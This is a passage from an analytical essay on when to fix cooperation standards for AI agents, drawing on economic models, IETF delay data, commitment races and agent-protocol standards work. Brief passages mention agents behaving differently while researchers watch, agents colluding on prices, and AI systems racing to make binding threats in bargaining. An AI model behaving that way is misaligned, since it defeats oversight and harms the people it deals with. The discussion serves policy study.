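Take vH = 10, vL = 0, s = 6, D = 1 and r = 0, which meet all three conditions. In the second period, the chance of finding a better technology adds (10 − 6)/4 = 1 point to the pair's payoff on average, and the chance of ending up on different technologies subtracts half a point. The gain from trying first is −1 + 0.5d, which is positive only if d exceeds 2. If D is 2 instead, the two second-period terms cancel, and the gain is −2 however much the second period matters. A modest network benefit can therefore be enough to rule out a trial.

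### What the numbers mean for agents

Choi wrote about telecommunications and computing, so applying the model to AI agents is an extrapolation, and the figures are only illustrative. Suppose two developers can each adopt either of two rules about when an offer lapses. D is what each gains when their agents follow the same rule, and s is the cost of changing an agent, its tests and any contracts that mention the old rule.

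Economists usually set d at 1 or below, because people prefer benefits sooner. Here d can be higher, because the second period may last longer than the trial or matter more. If developers expect four times as much business between agents after the trial as during it, d is 4 and trying first gains 1 point per user. But if new models make the result useless halfway through the second period, d falls to about 2 and the gain disappears. Findings about one model's dispositions can go out of date this quickly, while a lesson about enforceable contracts may stay useful for years.

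The formula multiplies both the benefits and the switching cost by d. That fits a future with more business and proportionally more of it to convert. If the second period is just longer and users incur the switching cost only once, the third condition can fail. Users who chose badly at the start would then have enough time to recover the cost of moving together to the other technology, so early agreement would be less risky than the formula implies.

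Small changes to the example can alter the decision:

| Change to the example | Gain from trying first | Trying first pays if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 + 0.5d | 2 |
| Network benefit rises to 2 | −2 | never |
| Switching cost falls to 5.5 | −1 + 0.625d | 1.6 |
| High value rises to 11 | −1 + 0.75d | 1.33 |
| Correlation rises to 0.5 | −1 − 0.25d | never |

The last row matters for agents because rival rules may succeed or fail for the same reason. If agents ignore their commitments, a rule requiring signed promises and one requiring a deposit may both work poorly. Developers would then have gone without a shared standard and still not learned which rule was better. A trial is more useful when the rules work in different ways, because a weakness in one may not affect the other.

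A lower switching cost favors trying first only up to a point. Suppose s falls to 2 while everything else stays the same. Users who agreed early and were disappointed would now gain by moving together to the other technology. This option adds 1.5 points to the expected second-period value of an early agreement, the same amount the trial offers. Trying first would then bring no gain to offset the 1 point of network benefit lost in the first period. As with the removable road, easy correction favors acting early, which is part of the case for modular standards.

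### Why users settle too early

Choi's main conclusion is that users agree on early standards more often than is good for them as a group. The cause lies in the second period, after each user has invested in its own technology. A user who switches bears the whole switching cost, s, but both users receive the network benefit, D. A user acting alone therefore switches only if the other technology is better by more than s − D, whereas the pair benefits whenever the difference exceeds s − 2D.

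Users who foresee that they may fail to converge will value a trial less, so they may agree on a standard at the start. In the example with two possible values, this never changes the decision as long as the three conditions hold, but it can with three values. Suppose each technology is equally likely to be worth 0, 4 or 16, independently of the other, with s = 7, D = 2 and d = 4.

If one technology turns out to be worth 4 and the other 0, the user of the worthless one would gain 6 by switching, 4 from the better technology and 2 from sharing it. The switching cost is 7, so that user doesn't switch. But the other user would also have gained 2, so switching would have left the pair better off by 1. The table shows how this affects the initial choice.

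| Plan | Expected points per user over both periods |
|---|---|
| Agree on one technology now | 43.3 |
| Try both, then let each user decide alone | 43.1 |
| Try both, with a binding promise to converge whenever the pair gains | 43.6 |

Without a binding promise, the two users standardize early, although both would be better off running a trial and then converging. The loss here is small. Choi proves that the bias is toward standardizing too early, but its size depends on the case.

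The user of the better technology could also solve the problem by paying the other user between 1 and 2 points to switch. Choi rules out such side payments, citing another economist's remark that they are more common in economics journals than in industry. An informal promise to converge wouldn't be enough, because the user who has to switch would be better off breaking it. Developers who want to try rival cooperation rules might therefore sign an agreement in advance on how they will pick a winner and who will pay for the conversion.

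Choi considers a case where the first user of the winning technology gets a larger share of the network benefits. This makes convergence even less likely, and so makes early agreement more attractive. A company whose agents already follow the winning rule could have this advantage over one that has to adopt it. But rivals do sometimes converge, as when IBM's message protocol merged into A2A.

The case where D exceeds s may be more relevant to agents than Choi's main one, because agents gain little from a rule on breach unless their partners follow it too, and language models can make software cheaper to rewrite. In this case, each user would rather switch than remain incompatible if the other stays, but would prefer that the other switch. If the technologies are close in value, the users may settle on the worse one because its user refuses to switch. They might also both stay or both switch,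 and remain incompatible. Choi points out that there is no inefficiency if they can coordinate on the better technology. A standards body could help here even without enforcement power, since each user would know what to expect of the other once the body named a winner.

If an early standard were a mistake, it would be hard to tell afterward, because nobody would know what the untried technology was worth. Choi suggests this may be why people tend to associate standardization with success. The opposite error is easier to see. A trial may find two technologies about equally good and leave users divided between them, and critics can then call it a waste. Choi argues that to judge a trial fairly, people should ask whether it was worth running given what they knew beforehand.

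### What the model leaves out

Choi's calculation adds up the two users' gains but leaves out harm to outsiders. A pricing rule that helped two sellers' agents collude could therefore have a large D at their customers' expense. When outsiders are at risk, the users' gains aren't enough to decide when to set a standard. A trial might spare outsiders from widespread use of a bad rule, or it might expose them to two bad rules instead of one.

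Learning in the model is also unrealistically quick. Choi notes that if trials gave only partial information, users would also have to decide when to stop them. Suppose two rules look almost equally good after a year of trials, and a second year would probably show which is better. The users would have to weigh the network benefit they would lose by waiting another year against the improvement they expect in their choice, and do so again each year. A technology's value can also change over time, as happens when developers replace the models their agents run on.

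In Choi's model, users don't try to manipulate the trial, but a company that owned one of the technologies might subsidize its use or publish only favorable results. Agents might also behave differently while researchers are watching. Either would make a trial less informative than it is in the model. A developer could also push others into switching by exaggerating how hard its own system is to convert.

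Only some of Choi's omissions favor early standardization. Choi assumes that writing an early standard costs nothing. If it does have a cost and outsiders can use the standard for free, each party has a reason to leave the work to others, and too few early standards may appear. Similarly, a technology with a low average value but a small chance of being excellent may be worth testing for the group, yet neither user wants to be the one who tests it. Choi also ignores converters between incompatible technologies. A good converter would let users keep some of the network benefit during a trial, though it couldn't reconcile rules that conflict on whether an offer is still open.

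### Can people learn about AI without using it?

Newer models of how quickly an economy should adopt AI focus on harm to others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning that people discover serious harms from its use, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage would follow.

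The longer a technology is used without a disaster, the less likely it is to be dangerous. In one illustration, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. The illustration also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology can't stop using it, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best plan for society takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, starting slowly and accelerating later.

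If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. When damages are small compared with output, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption. In either case, private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage.

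These results depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They reason that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. In this two-period model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

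This invented example uses Gans's setup. Full adoption brings 1 point of benefit per period, but there is a 35 percent chance that AI is harmful, in which case full adoption also does 3 points of damage per period. The two periods count equally. Without learning, nobody should adopt, because the expected value is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 per period. The table gives the expected total when society can learn. It assumes that society expands to full adoption in the second period if it has found no harm, and that this expansion is worthwhile.

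| How people learn, and whether they can undo adoption | Adopt fully at once | Adopt halfway first | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through use, reversible | **0.60** | 0.28 | 0 |
| Through use, irreversible | −0.10 | **0.10** | 0 |
| In a lab that detects harm half the time, reversible | 0.25 | 0.28 | **0.30** |
| In the same lab, irreversible | −0.10 | 0.10 | **0.30** |

When people can learn only through use, they learn nothing by waiting, so some early adoption is worthwhile even though it loses money on average in the first period. If they can reverse the adoption, they should adopt fully to find out for certain. When a lab will provide the evidence anyway, adopting early only adds risk.

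Gans also finds that learning can lead an optimistic society to adopt AI more slowly. With the chance of harm changed to 30 percent, a society that couldn't learn would adopt AI fully at once. If it can learn through use but can't reverse adoption, it does best to start by adopting AI in about 58 percent of the economy, so that it isn't fully committed if harm appears.

The two models differ mainly in how people discover harm, not in their logic. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption is a reason for caution, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might help people learn. Gans argues that lab tests are weakest where AI interacts with human behavior, since a lab may detect the direct effects of a new social media algorithm but miss how people adapt to it over time. For cooperation standards, the evidence supports both sides, because researchers can compare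 rules on contracts in simulations, but only wider use will show which conventions form.

A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines both ways of learning in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back, while information arrives both through use and over time. A regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it cares about harm to others. The paper shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one that the regulator will always have reason to stick to later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reached a similar result for adjustable quotas.

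The bodies that maintain agent protocols can't impose a cap like this, because developers can ignore them. A standard could still limit its scope, for example by covering only small transactions until trials at that scale have gone well. Participants would have to accept the limit voluntarily, and those who gain most from expansion would be the most tempted to leave.

A pilot is another option between full commitment and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the venture investor Tewari (2026), models a company that can deploy AI now, run a small pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Rapid progress can weaken the case for full deployment over waiting, because a system installed today may benefit only partly from later improvements. The model includes no other companies to coordinate with, so it is of little use for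 studying network effects.

A company that waits can buy a better model next year, but a standards committee benefits from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime. Rapid progress makes that knowledge go out of date sooner. Tewari's reason for delay therefore applies to standards only where better models also help people test and write rules.

These models of AI adoption also assume that whoever waits can hold back the technology. A committee that delays a cooperation standard doesn't stop developers from deploying agents, and it can learn from that deployment whether or not it sets a standard early. Gans's argument for early adoption therefore doesn't automatically support early standards. An early standard could reduce what people learn if it leads every developer to use the same rule. But watching agents that have no rule on breach won't show a committee how they would behave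 under one. To choose between two drafts, the committee needs developers to run agents under both, and Choi's model suggests that those developers should agree beforehand on how they will converge on one.

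## What makes delay costly

Developers can spend a year testing rival rules, but their agents will keep dealing with one another while they do. Some of those dealings will fail because the agents lack a shared rule. Others will succeed, and the habits behind them will become established practice that a later standard has to displace. Companies will also gain a stake in particular designs, and agents or their developers may make commitments that no later rule can undo.

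### Failed deals and settled habits

Tewolde and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much agents might lose without common rules. Their models achieved 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation without contracts and 80 percent with them. In a market where full cooperation would bring 100 points a year, the lack of contracts would lose 73 points a year. The real loss is probably much smaller, because it falls mainly on agents whose owners have no contract with each other.

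A committee will have trouble seeing this loss. When a misunderstanding prevents a deal, the buyer's agent tries another seller and nobody records a failure. A cautious company may forbid its agents to deal with strangers, which leaves no failed deal to count. The loss also grows with use. If the volume of dealings between agents doubled every six months, the loss in the second year without a standard would be four times the loss in the first.

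A committee that counted only the agents' own losses could also overstate the harm of waiting, because customers benefit while sellers' agents can't trust one another enough to fix prices.

A late standard also has to replace the practices that developed before it. When MCP's maintainers replaced a flawed login method, they had to leave the old one running. The burden of switching falls on the companies that followed the old practice and on partners who have to support both rules during the changeover, not on the committee that caused the delay.

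The harm from delay is hard to predict. If practice settles on roughly the rule a standards committee would have chosen, the committee can write down what people already do. Some habits may also disappear when developers replace a model, but the contracts and software built around those habits would remain.

### Companies that want their own design to win

Delay can make a standards committee slower. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured this effect at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Academic and government researchers dominated its early meetings, but companies sent more people as the internet became a business. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001.

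Simcoe first uses a bargaining model to explain why companies may fail to agree on a proposal they all know to be good. Each company has its own design, and the committee can adopt only one. Because designs improve over time, some delay is worthwhile. But the owner of the winning design gets a private benefit, such as royalties or a head start, so the others have a reason to hold out.

Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each gain 10 points from a standard, and the one whose design wins gains 4 more. Another round of talks would give each company an even chance of winning, but it would take 1 point from each and improve neither design. The company that is behind can accept 10 points now or hold out for an expected 10 + 2 − 1 = 11. It holds out, although the extra round reduces the companies' combined gain by 2 points.

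The leader could prevent this by paying its rival 1 point, which would leave the leader with 13 instead of the 11 it can expect from another round. But standards bodies often discourage cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust suits. Companies concede through technical compromises or cheap licenses instead, and the rival may gain less from these than the leader gives up. The leader will give up at most 3 points and the rival needs at least 1, so the talks continue if the rival gains less than a third of what the leader gives up.

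Simcoe tested the model on 2,601 proposals submitted to IETF committees between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each proposal, he counted the days from the first version to the last. He measured commercial interest by a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organizations on a committee's mailing list with .com or .net addresses in the year before the proposal arrived.

A committee with many company members might be slow because its technical problems are hard, rather than because the companies are in conflict. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared standards, which the IETF endorses, with informational and experimental documents, which it publishes through the same process but doesn't endorse. Companies have little reason to fight over the unendorsed documents. If commercial participation were associated with delays in both kinds, the likely cause would be hard problems or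 overworked reviewers. A delay in standards alone would point to conflict over the endorsement.

On average, standards took 774 days and unendorsed documents 595. In the basic estimate, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation widened the gap between them by 7.8 days. Over a 30-point rise, that comes to about eight months. Other methods gave different figures:

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Over a 30-point rise |
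|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 8 months |
| Standards and unendorsed documents matched for similarity | 6.8 | 7 months |
| Comparison within the same committee | 5.4 | 5 months |
| Correction for documents that changed track | 12.3 | 12 months |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 4 months |

Simcoe's 2008 draft gave a range of 5 to 8 days and a total of about seven months. People still cite those figures, but the 2010 version supersedes them. Simcoe's 2012 article in the *American Economic Review* keeps the main conclusion, that conflicts over who would benefit can be linked to the slowdown.

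The eight-month figure assumes that, without the conflict, standards would have sped up with more private-sector participation, as unendorsed documents did. In the basic estimate, standards took about 4.5 days longer for each point of participation, while unendorsed documents took 3.3 days less, and the eight months come from adding the two. Based on standards alone, commercial interest added about four months. Unendorsed documents also slowed down over the decade, by 31 days a year against 49 for standards, so much of the slowdown had causes other than fights over endorsement.

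Companies weren't assigned to committees at random, so this correlation can't establish the cause. More companies may have joined committees whose standards were difficult in ways that the unendorsed documents weren't. Authors may also have moved contested proposals to the unendorsed track to avoid a fight, which would hide part of the effect. Simcoe corrected for such moves by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in each first draft, because they indicate whether the authors intended to write a standard. The correction raised the estimate to 12.3 days, but with a wide margin of error. All the methods gave estimates in the same direction, which makes conflict a credible cause of delay, though the size of its effect remains uncertain.

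The study also doesn't show that setting standards faster would have been better. Simcoe found that standards that took longer were later cited more. Perhaps the disputes improved them, or perhaps important standards attract both disputes and citations. He didn't measure what users lost by waiting.

Other work suggests that long deliberation is a wasteful way to choose a standard. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models standard setting as a war of attrition, in which the side with the better proposal tends to hold out longer. In the model, picking a proposal at random on the first day sometimes does better, and a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is best. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, estimate that 60 percent of IETF proposals are good enough to publish but that only a third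 of those survive review, so about 40 good proposals in every 100 submitted are lost.

For agents, the most useful finding may be where the delays occurred. Simcoe's estimates ranged from no effect in some technical areas to nearly 12 days per point in others. The effect was largest for protocols close to the user, where new applications threatened companies' existing products. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, both sent proposals to a committee on instant messaging while fighting over that market. Protocols that carry data across the network had settled before the companies arrived and caused less trouble. Rules on bargaining and breach are more like instant messaging because they affect who gets the money.

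The IETF had an academic period to settle its basic protocols, but companies have run the main agent protocols from the start. A committee on agents would face commercial interests even if it started now, but it could start before companies have built products around rival rules on breach, when each has less to lose by giving way.

### Commitment races

Agents may also make binding commitments before any rule restrains them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that some agents would hurry to do so. He argues that an agent that chooses only by expected consequences, ignoring how the present situation came about, will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation.

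In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now does best by swerving. The advantage depends on what each driver knows when committing, rather than on who commits first. A driver who has seen the other's wheel fly out has to adapt, so each has a reason to commit before looking. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. AI agents in this position would likewise gain by committing before they learn about one another, although all of them would choose better if they learned more first.

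Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

In an invented case, A and B share 10 hours of computer time. Each hour is worth 1 point to whoever uses it, and B can use at most 5 hours. The Nash solution gives them 5 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 hours for A and 3.33 for B. If A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, they demand 11.67 hours in total, though only 10 are available. Each sees the other as the bully, and both have committed to fight.

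A delay in communication can cause the same trouble. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if it discovers that the demands clash. But an AI may refuse to make that promise if it expects others to take advantage by demanding more.

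People rarely end up in this position, but Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems might. A system able to rewrite its own code could make more drastic and more believable commitments than a person can. Some systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to need a good reputation. He thinks the possibility is worth studying but isn't certain that it is a big problem.

A common reply is that a sensible agent needn't give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then expects just under $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it committed. The same method works for any excessive demand, so the second agent would accept a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9. An agent known to act this way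 gives others no reason to race to commit first, and it can still avoid conflict, since it accepts most moderately unfair offers.

The reply works well if the agents agree on what is fair. If each sincerely thinks it deserves $6 and the other deserves $4, each will accept the other's demand for $6 with a probability just below 4/6. About a third of their deals then fail, although neither is trying to exploit the other. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post, finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on compatible ideas of fairness. A cooperation standard could help by naming one starting point for a fair division, if agents adopt it before they commit to their own ideas.

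Some remedies may also stop working if they come late. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "surrogate goals", in which an agent comes to care about something harmless so that others will threaten that instead of what its owner values. Less is then lost if bargaining fails and the other side carries out its threat. But the other side will accept the substitution only if the agent doesn't respond by demanding more, and the agent has a reason to keep its demands moderate only if it already cares about the surrogate when it sets them.

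Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from using this remedy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, which is a reasonable safety rule. If a conflict then makes it impossible to reach any human, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal when it most needs one. The Center expects advanced AIs to find and use such remedies by default, but thinks the stakes justify guarding against mistakes.

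Nobody has observed a commitment race between deployed agents, and today's agents are poorly equipped for one because their developers can change their instructions at any time and outsiders can't verify what an agent has bound itself to do. A large company is better placed to start a race, for example by announcing that all its agents will refuse any contract but its own, and it might even call its terms a standard. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore also a reason not to rush, because a rule that one party publishes early to pressure others into accepting it is itself a move in the race.

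### Irreversibility on both sides

Henry's forest and Arrow and Fisher's land gave planners one irreversible act to avoid, so the chance to learn counted in favor of holding back. Pollution policy can involve two. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers a pollutant that builds up over time, with climate change as the example. Society can cut emissions now, in case the damage turns out to be severe and permanent, or put off buying pollution controls, in case they turn out to be a waste. Either choice keeps one option open but gives up the other.

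*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, working paper; journal version 2000) explains how irreversibility biases ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The analysis is too favorable to acting now if a policy's costs can't be recovered, and too unfavorable if acting prevents permanent damage. Pindyck reports that when Kolstad assumed recoverable costs, faster learning justified lower initial emissions. When part of the cost was sunk, faster learning could justify either higher or lower initial emissions.

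Pindyck's simplest model shows two of the forces at work. A regulator can end emissions for good at a cost of K per unit of annual emissions. The yearly harm from each unit of pollutant fluctuates unpredictably, with no upward or downward trend. If each unit emitted adds one unit to the stock, the regulator should act once that harm reaches

K × r × (r + δ) × g/(g − 1), where g = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

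Here r is the interest rate, δ is the share of the pollutant that disappears each year, and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates. The first three factors are ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the last is the adjustment for uncertainty. With K at 1,000 and an interest rate of 4 percent, the regulator should act when yearly harm per unit reaches these levels:

| | 4% of the pollutant disappears each year | The pollutant is permanent |
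|---|---|---|
| Harm is known and constant | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Harm fluctuates by 20% a year | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Uncertainty doubles the level at which the regulator should act, because the money can't be recovered once spent. Permanent pollution halves that level, because each unit emitted does more damage in total. When both are present, the two effects cancel out.

Developers can't recover what they spend complying with a cooperation standard if it proves wrong. But while nobody acts, settled practice builds up like a pollutant, and how much that matters depends on how fast it fades. A committee can wait for better information if agents' bargaining habits disappear whenever a developer replaces the model, but waiting is an irreversible choice too if contracts and software preserve those habits for years.

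### Comparing the two costs

A simple calculation combines most of these losses. Let p be the chance that an early standard is wrong, w the loss from a year under the wrong standard, and k the loss from correcting it. Acting now then has an expected loss of p(w + k). If h is the loss from a year without a standard, and c the loss from displacing the practice that develops in that year, waiting has a loss of h + c. Acting now has the lower expected loss whenever p is below (h + c)/(w + k).

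The figures below are illustrative. In the first row, p = 0.4, w = 5, k = 10, h = 3 and c = 2.

| Case | Act now | Wait a year | Cheaper choice | Acting is cheaper if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6 | 5 | Waiting | 33% |
| Displacing practice costs more (c = 6) | 6 | 9 | Acting | 60% |
| Correcting a mistake costs less (k = 3) | 3.2 | 5 | Acting | 62.5% |

The last two rows each change one switching cost and leave the other alone, but the two will often change together. If language models make software easier to rewrite, they reduce both the cost of correcting a bad standard and the cost of displacing an old habit. Halving both from their starting values puts acting and waiting level at 4 points each. If both fall further, acting has the lower total, because easier rewriting does not recover the deals that fail during the wait.

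The formula assumes that waiting a year is certain to reveal the right standard. If there is still a chance q of error, the expected loss from waiting rises by q(w + k). With the starting figures, waiting loses its advantage once q exceeds one in fifteen. Findings about agents go out of date so quickly that few committees could promise to be that accurate.

Assuming that adopters discover a mistake after one year is equally generous to acting early. FIPA heard the main objection to its definitions in 1997 and still made them a full standard in 2002. If a bad rule lasts three years before anyone corrects it, the loss from acting early rises from 6 to 10 points. Even when the correction itself is easy (k = 3), the loss is 7.2 if the committee takes three years to admit the error, so waiting is again the better choice.

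Simcoe's estimates add little to the case against waiting. Private-sector participation in the IETF took most of a decade to rise 30 points. At that pace, waiting a year would add about three points, which would lengthen the committee's work by about three weeks and lose about 0.2 points to failed deals. Commercial interest in agents may grow much faster. If a one-year wait added the full eight months of delay, it would lose 7 points, and acting early would be better.

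### The internet's first congestion collapses

Internet engineers once waited for a failure before adopting a rule of conduct, and the wait did little lasting harm. In October 1986, the flow of data between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's campus, a few hundred yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, and further collapses followed. The network was working, but when computers sent more data than it could carry, it discarded some. The computers then sent the same data again, often too soon, until repeats took up most of the capacity.

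Van Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Michael Karels of the University of California, Berkeley, worked out a remedy for congestion in TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. A computer would start sending slowly and speed up as long as its data arrived. When data went missing, it would treat the loss as a sign of congestion, cut its rate sharply, and then speed up again more cautiously. Berkeley included the method in its version of the Unix operating system in 1988, and the next year the IETF's requirements for internet computers made it compulsory.

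This was a cooperation rule as well as a technical repair. A computer that ignored it could take more of the capacity that others gave up by slowing down, as a defector does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule spread anyway because it came built into the operating system, where few users would think of removing it. It also helped that computers following the rule could still exchange data with those that didn't, so they did not all have to switch at once.

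John Nagle, an engineer, had described this kind of collapse in 1984, so the engineers had warning. But they could act late without much harm, because the internet had only about 5,000 computers in late 1986, most of them at universities, research laboratories and government sites. Everyone noticed the failure, and the lost data could be sent again. The engineers also learned from the collapses what a rule had to prevent, which made a wrong choice less likely.

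Some failures among agents might be just as easy to fix late. If agents flood one another with repeated offers, their operators will see the traffic and the bills, and can turn the agents off. Many agents also run on a few companies' models, so a remedy could spread in one update, much as Jacobson's spread through Berkeley's software.

Unlike repeated offers, broken promises and secret collusion don't slow the network down in a way that everyone notices, and agents already handle business for large companies. The damage can also be harder to undo. An engineer can resend a lost packet, but a buyer may never recover a payment to a dishonest agent, and a firm can't take back secrets that its agent disclosed. If agents became able to bind themselves as Kokotajlo describes, neither side might be able to stop the first failure. Waiting for a first collapse makes sense for repeated offers, where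 operators can see the damage and undo it, but it would be a poor way to learn about commitments.

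## Fixing some parts early and keeping them cheap to change

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge advised people who can't foresee a technology's effects to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to find, do little damage in the meantime, and take little time or money to undo. He thought societies could then avoid having to choose between acting in ignorance and acting too late.

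A rule can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a standard keeps every price quote open for ten minutes and that proves too long, sellers will complain and a committee can shorten the period in an afternoon. A rule that helps sellers collude could be just as quick to change, but customers who overpay may never find out, so the committee may not learn that the rule needs changing.

Audley Genus and Andy Stirling reviewed this advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). They think it is still useful, but they want more attention to power and to whether those who make decisions about technology are accountable to others. Their criticism also applies to agent protocols, where a design may be technically easy to correct but stay in place because those who could change it benefit from it. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, so its users depend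 on them to admit mistakes.

### A timetable for each part

Developers can set different parts of a cooperation standard at different times. A standard has at least six parts, and the case for waiting differs between them. The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of these things.

| Part | How long present knowledge will last | How fast practice hardens | What delay costs | What to settle early |
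|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Long | Fast | A lot, because other parts rely on it | How an agent proves who runs it |
| Discovery | Long | Fairly fast | Little | Where to look for an agent's description |
| Authorization | Long for one agent, short for chains of agents | Fast | A lot | Access by one agent to one service |
| Commitments | Long | Slowly so far | More as use grows | A signed record of each promise |
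| Bargaining | Short | Unknown | A moderate amount | A few defaults, such as when an offer lapses |
| Responses to breach | Mixed | Unknown | Little for small deals, a lot for large ones | Notice of the breach and a person to contact |

The case for an early rule is clearest for identity. Digital signatures use cryptography that works the same way whichever model an agent runs on. Without a reliable identity, an agent that cheats can come back under a new name, so neither reputation nor penalties will deter it. Discovery is less urgent, because agents can read descriptions in ordinary language and a search service could handle several formats.

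Authorization needs to be split into access to a single service and permission passed along a chain of agents. Engineers have long experience with the first, although MCP's first login method shows that they can still get it wrong. They know much less about chains. If a traveler's agent uses a booking agent, which uses a payment agent, somebody has to decide how much of the traveler's permission to pass on at each step. Setting a rule for chains early could leave insecure software in use for years.

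Singh argued in the 1990s that an outsider can check a public promise but not a private intention, and this still holds. A standard could therefore specify early how agents record who promised what, to whom and until when, and leave the content of the promises to the agents. In bargaining, however, agents' dispositions can reverse within a year, so a detailed code of conduct would soon be out of date. A default time for offers to lapse would stay current even if those dispositions changed.

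Penalties for breach are the riskiest rules to set too early. An automatic penalty that treats an honest delay as cheating could start a round of retaliation between agents that both meant to cooperate. A duty to notify the other side and name a responsible person does little harm if it proves unnecessary. The committee could compare penalties in sandbox trials before choosing one.

The parts also depend on one another. A penalty needs a record of the promise, and the record needs to be tied to an identity, so a mistake about identity would affect everything built on it. This is a reason both to settle identity early and to settle as little of it as possible.

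### What official bodies have covered by late 2026

Governments and standards organizations have started with identity, discovery and messaging. Judging by their own documents and announcements, none has yet set rules for bargaining or binding commitments between agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. When Bucknall and colleagues reviewed it, the initiative had supported a request for comments on security and a concept paper on identity and authorization. Both are preparatory steps that come before writing a standard.

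China has gone further. On June 26, 2026, its national standards administration presented seven guidance documents on connecting agents. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) lists one of them with a date of May 22. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), more than 70 companies helped write the documents, which cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of agents, discovery, interaction and the use of tools.

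Under this system, a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues an identity code and credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The part on interaction distinguishes dealings between two agents, within a group, and in mixtures of the two. The ministry's summary mentions no rules on offers, promises or breach. It could have left out such details, but the administration's plans also suggest a gap. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies that follow Chinese standards, standards on agent auditing and trading are still to come. If the trading standards cover how agents make deals, China could have the first official rules on the subject.

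The Chinese plan is meant to keep early decisions easy to correct. The administration issues guidance first, tests it with pilot users, and intends to make the identity code compulsory only after hearing from them. Ma (2026) adds in *The Agent's Architecture* that guidance leaves room for several technologies and that the first pilot zone is Haidian, a district of Beijing. Changes will be easiest during the pilots. Once the code is mandatory, every agent operating in China may need one, and SESEC also expects China to propose its protocols to international bodies.

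Foreign developers could then face two identity systems, which no adapter could connect because only a registered provider may issue a code. The case for early agreement is strongest for identity, but identity may also be the first part to split along national lines.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has a set of documents on how agents find tasks and communicate. They describe common formats for tasks and messages, and requirements for platforms that run agents. In July 2026, the ITU announced a group on trust and identity that will also look at keeping agents' behavior accountable (ITU, 2026). That work could eventually lead to rules on broken promises, but the group is only starting to develop its frameworks.

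The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, hosts a community group on agent protocols. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) lists messages about meetings, voice agents and a way to describe what agents' communications mean. Nothing in the list is about bargaining, though one month's subject lines are weak evidence. W3C's community groups can't issue W3C standards.

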